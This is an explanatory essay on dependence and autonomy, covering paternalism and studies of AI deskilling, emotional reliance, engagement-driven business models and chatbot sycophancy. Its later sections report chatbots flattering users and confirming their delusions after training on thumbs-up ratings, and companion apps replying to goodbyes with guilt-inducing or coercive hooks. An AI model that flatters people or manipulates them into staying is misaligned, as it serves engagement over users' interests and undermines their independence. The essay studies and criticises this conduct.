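A retired judge who pays a housekeeper may not know how his washing machine works, but nobody has a duty to teach him. He knows what he is giving up, he can afford to hire another housekeeper, and he has better uses for his time. People like him are the reason the duty to build adults' abilities when they haven't asked for help is so weak.

A preference for depending on others deserves less weight if the dependence produced it. Mackenzie describes a child who grows up poor in a household that does not value formal learning, and who may have little idea what an education could do for him. When people stop wanting what they have no chance of getting, philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The idea is useful but easy to abuse, because a helper can dismiss any preference he dislikes as adaptive. It is safer to ask whether the person knows what she could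 regain, and whether she has tried. If Ruth spends a week with the banking app and then hands it back to Martin, he should believe that she prefers his help.

Ruth can release him from teaching her, but some of his duties are harder to waive. According to a passage quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, Goodin held that responsibilities to a dependent person "precede and constrain any bargain" between the two parties. That seems right for the duty to keep open her option of leaving the arrangement. If Ruth agreed never to look at a bank statement again, she would give up her means of finding out that the agreement was a mistake.

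### Independence as another form of paternalism

A helper who imposes independence on someone for their own good is still being paternalistic. If Martin refused to make supper until Ruth learned to cook it, he would be steering her for her own good, just as he would if he locked her out of the kitchen.

The political theorist Marion Smiley, whose account Mackenzie uses, thinks paternalism is objectionable chiefly because it expresses or prolongs domination. She proposed that state protection is not paternalistic if it has enough public support that citizens count as imposing it on themselves, applies to all of them, creates conditions in which they can exercise freedom, and is run by officials who answer to the public. A sheltered housing scheme would come close to meeting these conditions if its residents voted to take turns cooking and the warden had to defend any exceptions at a monthly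 meeting. The scheme would fail to meet them if the warden cancelled meals for three residents because she considered them lazy.

Even in the better scheme, someone who voted against it still has to peel the potatoes, so wide support doesn't entirely remove the objection. A marriage has no majority to appeal to, so Martin needs Ruth's agreement.

English courts have tried to protect people in a way that returns control to them. As *Capturing and Promoting the Autonomy of Capacitous Vulnerable Adults* explains, when the High Court intervenes in the lives of vulnerable adults with mental capacity, its main purpose should be to let them make their own decisions again. The Court of Appeal confirmed this power to intervene in 2012, in a case about an elderly couple and the son who lived with them. The local authority alleged that he was bullying them and pressing his father to sign over the house.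 An order restraining the son could let the parents decide for themselves. Moving them into a care home against their will would have kept them safe from him but denied them the choice of where to live.

Courts and clinicians often treat vulnerability and autonomy as opposites. In *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy*, Jonathan Lewis examines how their efforts to protect people can harm the autonomy of adults who are competent to make their own decisions.

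### Neglect under a better name

We have good reason to distrust appeals to independence from a public body that is trying to save money. A council can halve a disabled woman's home help and tell her that it is promoting her independence. Mackenzie agrees with Fineman that talk of autonomy and personal responsibility often masks injustice and shifts the burden of dealing with it from the state onto individuals.

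Fostering independence differs from neglect in ways an outsider can check. A helper who is building someone's capacity finds out what that person can do before withdrawing any help, reduces it only as they improve, and restores it if they get worse. A council that halves everyone's hours of help on the same day does none of this. Teaching a person to manage also tends to take more staff time at the start, so a programme that saves money from its first week is probably doing little teaching.

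Fostering independence takes time that other people may need more. If a nursing assistant has eight residents to dress, and each would take sixteen minutes longer to dress alone, she would need another 128 minutes every morning, and some residents would still be in bed at eleven. Cutting back help also leaves more needs unmet at first, as in the skill model. The assistant can't have a duty to do all this on her own. She could give two residents the extra time each day, in rotation, which would take 32 minutes. The rest of the duty falls on whoever decides how many assistants the home employs.

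### Ruth wants the accounts back

Protecting someone now can conflict with building her ability to manage on her own later. Ruth can follow a column of figures again, slowly, and wants to run the household's money as she used to. But last month she nearly gave her card number to a caller claiming to be from the bank. The money is safer this year if Martin keeps the accounts, but if he dies first, she will have to deal with such callers alone and out of practice.

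They could avoid much of the conflict by letting her practise where mistakes are cheap, for example by putting the food money into a separate account that only she controls. Let $c$ be what she is likely to lose while learning, $p$ the chance that practice will work, $q$ the chance that she will one day have to manage alone, and $L$ what she would then lose without the skill. Counting only money, practice is worthwhile if:

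$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth's mistakes while practising would cost about £300, that there is a 40 per cent chance she will have to manage alone, and that she would then lose £5,000 if she had not learned. Practice is worthwhile if the chance that it teaches her is above 15 per cent. An occupational therapist who has watched her pay a few bills could probably tell whether that chance is closer to 50 per cent or 5 per cent.

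Practising on their joint savings of £40,000 would be harder to justify. If a fraudster had a 5 per cent chance of taking all the money, the expected loss would be £2,000, and practice would break even only if it were certain to work.

The calculation leaves out how much Ruth minds having no say. She is competent and may reasonably decide that running her own account is worth £300 to her even if she never gets good at it. But half of the joint savings are Martin's, and he would be poor too if they vanished, so he can refuse to let her practise on those. He has no such claim on her pension, so if she wants to manage that herself, he should give her the password, even though she may lose some of it.

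## Does using AI make people less able to do without it?

Ruth could also get help with the bank from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that companies train on huge amounts of text so that they can reply to almost any request. A chatbot might take Ruth through a payment slowly until she could make the next one herself, or it might just tell her which button to press each time she asked. Pupils, programmers and lonely people already use chatbots in both ways, and researchers have begun to study how they manage afterwards.

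People can end up less able either by losing a skill or by never learning it, and the results are easy to misread if the two are confused. A boy who copied all his homework is as capable as he was last year but less capable than he would have been if he had done it himself. Most experiments on AI test for this failure to learn, though people often call both problems "deskilling". Surveys of whether people feel dependent on AI don't measure either.

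### Practising with the answer at hand

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, some had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. The school had assigned pupils to classrooms at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start.

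| Practised with | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did much better in practice, then scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than pupils who had never had it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 30 per cent. These pupils still believed they had learned as much as anyone else. Those with GPT Tutor believed it had improved their exam scores, but they did no better than the textbook group.

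The plain chatbot was also bad at mathematics. The pupils' commonest message was "What is the answer?", and the answer it gave was right only 51 per cent of the time. Bastani and colleagues therefore asked whether its mistakes had misled them. They estimated how the harm varied with the chatbot's error rate on the matching practice problem. If $L$ is the share of its answers with logical errors and $A$ the share with arithmetic errors, their estimates give:

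$$\text{effect on exam score} = -0.035 - 0.029\,L - 0.099\,A$$

On average, $L$ was 0.42 and $A$ was 0.08, which gives an effect of about −0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot that never made a mistake would still have lowered pupils' scores by 0.035, nearly two-thirds of the harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. That is plausible, but the 0.035 has a standard error of 0.027, so the data are also compatible with an error-free chatbot doing no harm.

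GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but teachers had given it two things the plain chatbot lacked: a rule against handing over answers, and the correct solutions with a list of common mistakes. The experiment can't show which of the two prevented the harm. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment also can't show whether the gap would have lasted until the end of term.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults who already knew a related skill. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code new to the engineers. Half could ask an AI assistant, which the newsletter Engineer's Codex identifies as GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

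The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent. Those without it averaged 67 per cent according to the text of a research summary published by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, but about 65 according to its chart. The lower figure is probably right, because Engineer's Codex reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point scale, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned to find them.

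Engineers in the AI group used the assistant in different ways. Four handed over the whole task and averaged 39 per cent in the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the engineers without AI. This fits the idea that help does harm when it replaces practice. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who cared more about understanding Trio may have asked better questions and learned more. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it did not measure who would know Trio better after using it at work for a month.

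It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI. A colleague who wrote the code for them might have had the same effect, and Anthropic lists the comparison with human help as an open question. Avorn and Langer got a similar result in 1982 by helping nursing-home residents with a jigsaw puzzle.

### Tutors that leave people better off

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given no help. They improved slightly more than those given help written by human tutors, though the difference could be due to chance.

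The comparison groups were different, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the Turkish one. The Turkish pupils without AI had a textbook and their own notes, whereas the comparison group here had nothing to turn to when they got stuck. AI help can be much better than no help without being better than a decent textbook.

In a Harvard trial reported in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor against a harder standard, a well-run class. The 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The designers had given it worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time, so it resembled GPT Tutor more than the plain chatbot. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that six weeks of after-school English sessions with a GPT-4 chatbot and a teacher raised test scores by about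 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison pupils had no extra sessions, so some of that gain probably came from the additional hours of English.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about disadvantaged pupils. An AI mentor could help them manage their own learning when its designers barred it from giving answers and had it ask about strategy instead. All these tools leave part of the work to the learner, which is something like scaffolding. They are good evidence that AI need not weaken the people it helps, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a pupil with a phone can leave the tutor and ask a plain chatbot for the answer.

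Most of this research used models that are now out of date. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, or between short and long courses. That is mildly reassuring, but both models are old. A current model would rarely get a school problem wrong, which would make it a better tutor but also make it easier for students to avoid the work.

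### Losing a skill one already had

The best-known evidence of a real loss comes from medicine, and involves an AI system that is not a chatbot. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside a patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then did some examinations with it and some without. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

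The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the AI caused the fall, it quickly affected even experts. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and it didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later months. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have missed more because they were tired.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully but kept the ability. Someone who has spent three months waiting for a box to appear on a screen may look less carefully without it, then look carefully again after a week. Nobody tested whether the doctors would recover this way. Until they did, their patients would have been just as badly off as if the ability itself had been lost.

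A sudden ban is another way to test whether people can manage without AI. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month after the country's data-protection authority intervened. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. During the ban, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks.

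The novices, who might seem most likely to depend on ChatGPT, did better without it. This counts against the idea that a few months' use leaves programmers helpless. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, some Italians probably got around the block, and programmers did not yet hand over whole projects to AI. A ban today would be a much harder test of whether programmers can work without AI.

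### Corrected beliefs and no new skill

A chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief protects them from acting on it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked whether it also helps them spot the next falsehood. Participants saw news headlines with pictures, half of them fake. They judged four alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the right answer, and then judged new ones alone. They did this three times over four weeks. The results cover the 67 of 105 recruits who finished and paid attention.

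Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with the chatbot. But on new items that they judged alone just after a discussion, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

That 15.3-point fall is poor evidence that people lost a skill. They made those judgments at the end of a 40-minute session, and by the third session they may have been bored. At the start of each session, when they were fresh, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Each session also used different items, so the last batch may have been harder, and no comparison group did the task without AI. The study better supports the more modest claim that the dialogues built no lasting skill, since the interval suggests that any improvement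 was probably small.

The chatbot did for these people what Martin does for Ruth when he hangs up on a fraudulent caller. One participant said of the AI's fact-checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". Eighteen of the 67 began by doubting the chatbot and ended by saying it had taught them something. Rani and colleagues think these eighteen were mistaken, and they may well have been, but the decline the researchers cite is for the whole group, not for those eighteen.

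The transcripts suggest that the chatbot might do better by asking guiding questions. When it did, people tended to do slightly worse at judging the item under discussion but better at judging later ones. A tutor would expect that, because a question gives the learner something to do. But Rani and colleagues checked 21 kinds of conversational move, and with that many tests, one or two links this strong could turn up by chance.

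### People who feel they depend on AI

Self-reports are more alarming than the tests. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed 13 junior software developers, most of whom thought they learned less deeply with AI than they would by reading, searching and making mistakes. One said that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". People can be wrong about this in either direction, as the Turkish pupils were.

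The developers may be more reliable about whom they now ask for help. Twelve of the 13 accounts describe AI answering questions about code that would once have gone to a senior colleague. If colleagues get out of the habit of answering, the developer has fewer alternatives to AI, and in Emerson's theory she depends on it more even if her own skill is unchanged. Programmers may already have fewer people to ask on Stack Overflow, a website where they answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

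Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their scores on other researchers' AI dependence questionnaires did not indicate dependence. Many of these questionnaires borrow from the study of addiction.

The addiction questionnaires may measure the wrong thing. Few of these young people seemed to use chatbots mainly to manage their feelings. They associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, which is heavy reliance that some of them could probably stop without much trouble. But they also described abilities wasting away and feeling inadequate, which the questionnaires might miss. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so their survey is evidence of lost confidence more than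 of lost skill. Lost confidence can still do harm, because a student who thinks she can't write an essay may never start one.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a paper from the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, examines 334 Reddit posts by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. Some escaped into role-play, others treated the chatbot as a friend or lover, and others could not stop asking it questions. The posts are good evidence that some people are distressed and have trouble stopping. They can't show how common this is, because people who are content with their chatbots have little reason to post about quitting them. It is also uncertain whether "addiction" is the right word, and Milton and colleagues warn that using the medical term risks treating ordinary habits as illness.

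### Loneliness and emotional reliance

The largest trial of emotional reliance is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for four weeks. Participants either typed or spoke to it, and were assigned to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters, or anything they liked. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and depended on it more emotionally.

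Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of conversation, but each person decided how long to spend on it, so the trial can't show that spending longer with a chatbot made people lonelier. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The effects of the kind of conversation were smaller and mixed. For instance, people who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one was worse than not using one.

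There is also evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing social or emotional contact. Talking to one reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The chatbots continued to reduce loneliness when people talked to them every day for a week.

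Both sets of findings could be true. A widower might feel better after every evening chat with a chatbot and, over a year, ring his sister less often. Baltes thought a nurse's company could similarly comfort a resident while rewarding her for needing help. But if the widower has no sister to ring, the chats may do him only good. A study by Chandra and colleagues, cited by Milton and colleagues, found that people grew more attached to a chatbot over time while largely keeping up their relationships with other people. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give some lonely people a chatbot companion and others none, then count how often each group saw friends a year later.

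### Severe reliance in ordinary use

Unlike trials with volunteers, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, drawing on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, another version of Claude graded the conversations for signs of trouble. One scale measured reliance. Moderate reliance meant that a user had difficulty functioning without AI and became distressed when it was unavailable, and severe reliance meant that they could not function without it at all. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first.

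Anthropic's summary reports severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and moderate reliance in roughly 1 in 500. Severe reliance was rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 that showed it. These figures are shares of conversations, not users. People who can't get through the day without Claude probably talk to it very often, which would make the share of users lower than the share of conversations. But many of their conversations may show no sign of reliance, which would have the opposite effect.

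The grading was also rough. Over 95 per cent of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that is a loose standard for a rare condition, because a moderate case that Claude graded as severe would still count as agreement. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise count.

Many of the people whose reliance was moderate or severe had little other support. About a quarter had none they could use, because friends and family were absent or estranged or because the users had rejected them. A single conversation can't show whether Claude drove other people out of users' lives or users turned to Claude because they had nobody else.

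Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, tell a woman her husband is a narcissist, or write every message a man sends his girlfriend. They treated reliance as making such distortion more likely, and the two did tend to occur together.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have followed what Claude told them and acted against their own values or adopted judgments they did not really hold. Part of that drop comes from the method, because the researchers counted regret as one sign that this had happened. Users who appeared to have come to believe something false and acted on it continued to give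 high ratings, presumably because they still believed it.

The ratings come from people who chose to give one, and the finding concerns distortion, not reliance itself. Even so, companies have reason not to treat a thumbs up as proof that they have helped someone. Companies use human preferences to train their models, often through a second program that learns to score replies as people would. Sharma and colleagues tested one such program from Anthropic on 360 prompts written to invite harmful help. It neither strongly favoured the harmful replies nor reliably disfavoured them.

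### Does a lost skill matter if the tool stays?

If a longer and better study found that people who use AI lose skills, those people might reasonably answer that they still have the AI. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. She has lost a skill but is not disempowered in their sense, because they think losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

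This is a sensible test, and it explains why losing some skills should worry us more than losing others. Telling real news from fake is part of seeing the world accurately. Finding faults in code is too, in a smaller way, because a programmer who can't do it can't tell when the AI has made a mistake, and she needs that skill most when she is using AI. Forgetting how to spell "accommodate" matters much less.

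But the test leaves out what happens if the tool goes away or becomes expensive. A translator who can no longer work without AI may see the world clearly, hold her own values and act on them, and still have to pay whatever a provider charges. Competition gives her some protection, since she can switch providers. It gives less to someone who has spent two years confiding in one chatbot, because he has no such history with the others.

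The case for keeping a skill therefore depends on how likely someone is to need it alone and how much would go wrong if they no longer had it. The same considerations applied when Ruth was deciding whether to practise with the food money. A tourist who has never learned to read a map will at worst have a long walk when her phone dies. A doctor who moves to a hospital without the AI system will have to look for adenomas unaided from the first morning, and her patients will bear the consequences if she misses any.

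## How does design for engagement conflict with users' independence?

Whether a chatbot teaches Ruth to pay a bill or just tells her which button to press depends partly on what its provider, the company that runs it, counts as success. A provider, like the physiotherapist who charges by the session, may earn more from a customer who keeps needing help. But the physiotherapist knows Ruth and can see when she no longer needs him. A provider with millions of users relies on figures such as how many people come back each week, and can end up designing for dependence even if nobody at the company wants it.

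### When progress looks like a lost customer

A company earns money as long as people keep using its product. Someone who learns to do a task herself may use the product less or cancel. If she does, engagement (how often, how long and how persistently people use the product) falls, and the company counts her progress as a loss.

An example original to this reference, with invented figures, shows how much money could be at stake. Let $p$ be the monthly price of a subscription and $c$ the share of subscribers who cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for $1/c$ months and pays:

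$$p + p(1-c) + p(1-c)^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{c}$$

If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays 20 months and pays $400. If the provider redesigns the chatbot to teach people to manage alone, and monthly cancellations rise to 10 per cent, the average subscriber stays 10 months and pays $200.

People who leave satisfied may recommend the product. If each subscriber brings in half a new one on average, and the newcomers do the same, the provider collects $200 + $100 + $50 and so on, which adds up to $400 again. But someone who learned from a chatbot how to pay her gas bill probably won't bring in that many new subscribers.

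Companies usually test a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. Suppose a hundred people get the teaching version and ten cancel in the first month, five because they can now manage on their own and five because the lessons bored them. The test shows only that ten people cancelled, against five in the other group. A manager with a retention target would drop the teaching version and have no reason to think she had harmed anyone. She could ask people why they left, but that takes longer and many would not reply.

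What people want in the moment can also conflict with what they want overall. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. Similarly, Ruth might demand the answer at nine in the evening although she started using the chatbot to learn. Knox and colleagues list commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of harm from AI companions, but they did not test these hypotheses. They note that the designers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

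### What each business model pays for

Advertising ties a chatbot company's revenue to screen time more loosely than critics of advertising often suggest. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports that most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as a sale. A man who spends an hour describing his depression may therefore earn OpenAI nothing, especially since the company has said it will keep ads away from mental health. A woman who asks one question about running shoes and clicks on an ad may earn it a few dollars.

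Longer conversations still give a company more chances to show ads. Google now puts what it calls "multiturn" ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. These appear when people ask follow-up questions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, so Google has a reason to keep Ruth asking which kettle to buy. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* also warns that a company might train the model itself to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

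With a flat subscription, the provider receives the same $20 from someone who asks one question a month as from someone who asks a thousand, but the thousand questions need far more computing. If a heavy user costs $25 a month to serve, the provider loses $5 a month on that user. Its most profitable customers are those who pay but seldom use the product. A subscription therefore gives the provider a reason to make people feel they could not do without the product, but no reason to prolong their conversations.

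A provider that charges for each request earns more as customers hand over more work. Most customers are businesses, which have a financial reason to cut waste. But if a firm saves money this year by having AI do all of a programmer's debugging, she may lose her skill at finding faults, and neither the firm paying for the AI nor the provider is immediately harmed.

OpenAI uses all three models. Its advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026 (Mint, *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*), about 2.5 per cent of the company's total revenue (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*). By late October it was showing ads in 89 countries (Geo News, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*, 2026), but only on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. Those two plans account for most of ChatGPT's roughly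 one billion weekly users, so advertising could affect most users even though it brings in little of the revenue.

Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude. It sells subscriptions, but it told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that it expects usage fees to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who had spent $100 one year earlier were now spending roughly $900. Usage fees pay well when customers do more with a product, but the increase doesn't show whether those customers had become dependent or had just found more uses for it.

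A company can also change its business model after people have come to rely on its product. In March, Google said it showed no ads to people who connected their other apps to AI Mode, and that this was not changing "right now". Within months it was testing ads there, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google had said it expected ads to come eventually, so it did not break a promise, but people who read only the first half of the statement could have felt misled.

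Under these models, no provider earns more when a user learns to manage alone. A fixed price for a course would come closer to rewarding that. A company that charged Ruth £30 to teach her the banking app would earn the same fee if she learned it in a day as if she took longer, and would spend less on computing.

### Training a chatbot to please

Even a provider that ignored revenue could produce a chatbot that pleases people against their own interests. When a company trains a chatbot by scoring its replies, high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely, so if part of the score comes from users' immediate approval, the chatbot will tend to give people what they like at that moment. A pupil with an essay due tomorrow will probably prefer a finished essay to a question about her second paragraph. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and other researchers linked this kind of training to sycophancy, the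 tendency to flatter people or agree with them in order to please them.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

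The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's own early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people can favour agreeable replies. With so many changes at once, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

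OpenAI's checks had not caught the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy and did not yet draw on its research on emotional reliance. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would in future block a release over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

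OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon find tiresome, but it may not help with dependence, because someone who can no longer write a letter without ChatGPT may be satisfied with it for years.

The episode shows that a company can make its product worse for users by following what they say they like, though it does not show that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to take up people's time. Later evidence suggests that the problem went beyond one bad update. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic replies made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet people rated those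 replies more highly and were more likely to want to use the chatbot again. Users of Claude likewise gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices.

### Answering a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to reply while they are still there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at three collections of conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of them. The figure passed 50 per cent in the longest conversations.

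Researchers tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, with 200 conversations on each app. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four friendly messages as the user, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59 per cent of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit.

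People usually quote the average for the first five apps, which was 37.4 per cent. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31 per cent. Both averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so neither measures how often a typical user gets such a reply.

It is also unclear why the chatbots behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause was training or instructions from developers. Character.ai also offers millions of user-created characters, and a user who writes a jealous boyfriend will probably get jealous replies. The apps' business models explain only some of the differences between them. Flourish had no ads or paid extras, which fits the idea that money was the cause, but Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate among the other five apps.

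The researchers then tested the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for fifteen minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of reply each person received, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

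| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say before you go | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs your arm and says you are not going | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| You're leaving without giving me an answer? | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| You're leaving already? | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
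| Please don't leave, I need you | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, and the promise of one more thing kept them longest. De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone who got an ordinary goodbye wrote anything more. The extra time was about 80 seconds, which would add up to more than 16 hours a year for someone who said goodbye twice a day, if the replies kept working.

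People did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hook were more curious about what the chatbot would say next than those who got an ordinary goodbye, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. One person whose arm Jessie had just "grabbed" offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

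The participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to go on chatting. But they had already finished the time they were paid for, and they did not know they would get a small bonus for staying. The experiments are good evidence that a well-timed hook delays people for a minute or so, but they were too short to show whether hooks make people dependent over months.

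The risk to a company depends on the tactic. People who read the needy and coercive replies were more inclined to quit the app, to warn others about it, and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" hook had no measurable effect of this kind, although people recognised it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. Competition may therefore discourage clumsy manipulation but not the most effective kind. But reading one line from an imaginary app is very different from deciding whether to cancel a real one. Someone fond of a character might forgive its neediness, and might tire of the hook after many evenings.

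Some companies also make an emotional appeal to users who try to delete their accounts. Karen Shen and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia, who collected the Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, found that Character.ai showed these users a pop-up warning that they would lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together" (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*).

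The company is easier to hold responsible for this message than for the clingy goodbyes, because the message was an automatic pop-up, not a character's reply in a conversation. A company should warn people that deleting an account will erase their conversations, but one plain sentence would be enough. This message instead presents leaving as the end of a love affair. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who feel guilty about abandoning their chatbot. The message probably makes leaving hardest for people like them, who may also be the people who most need to leave. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that courts could treat design that encourages dependence as a product defect.

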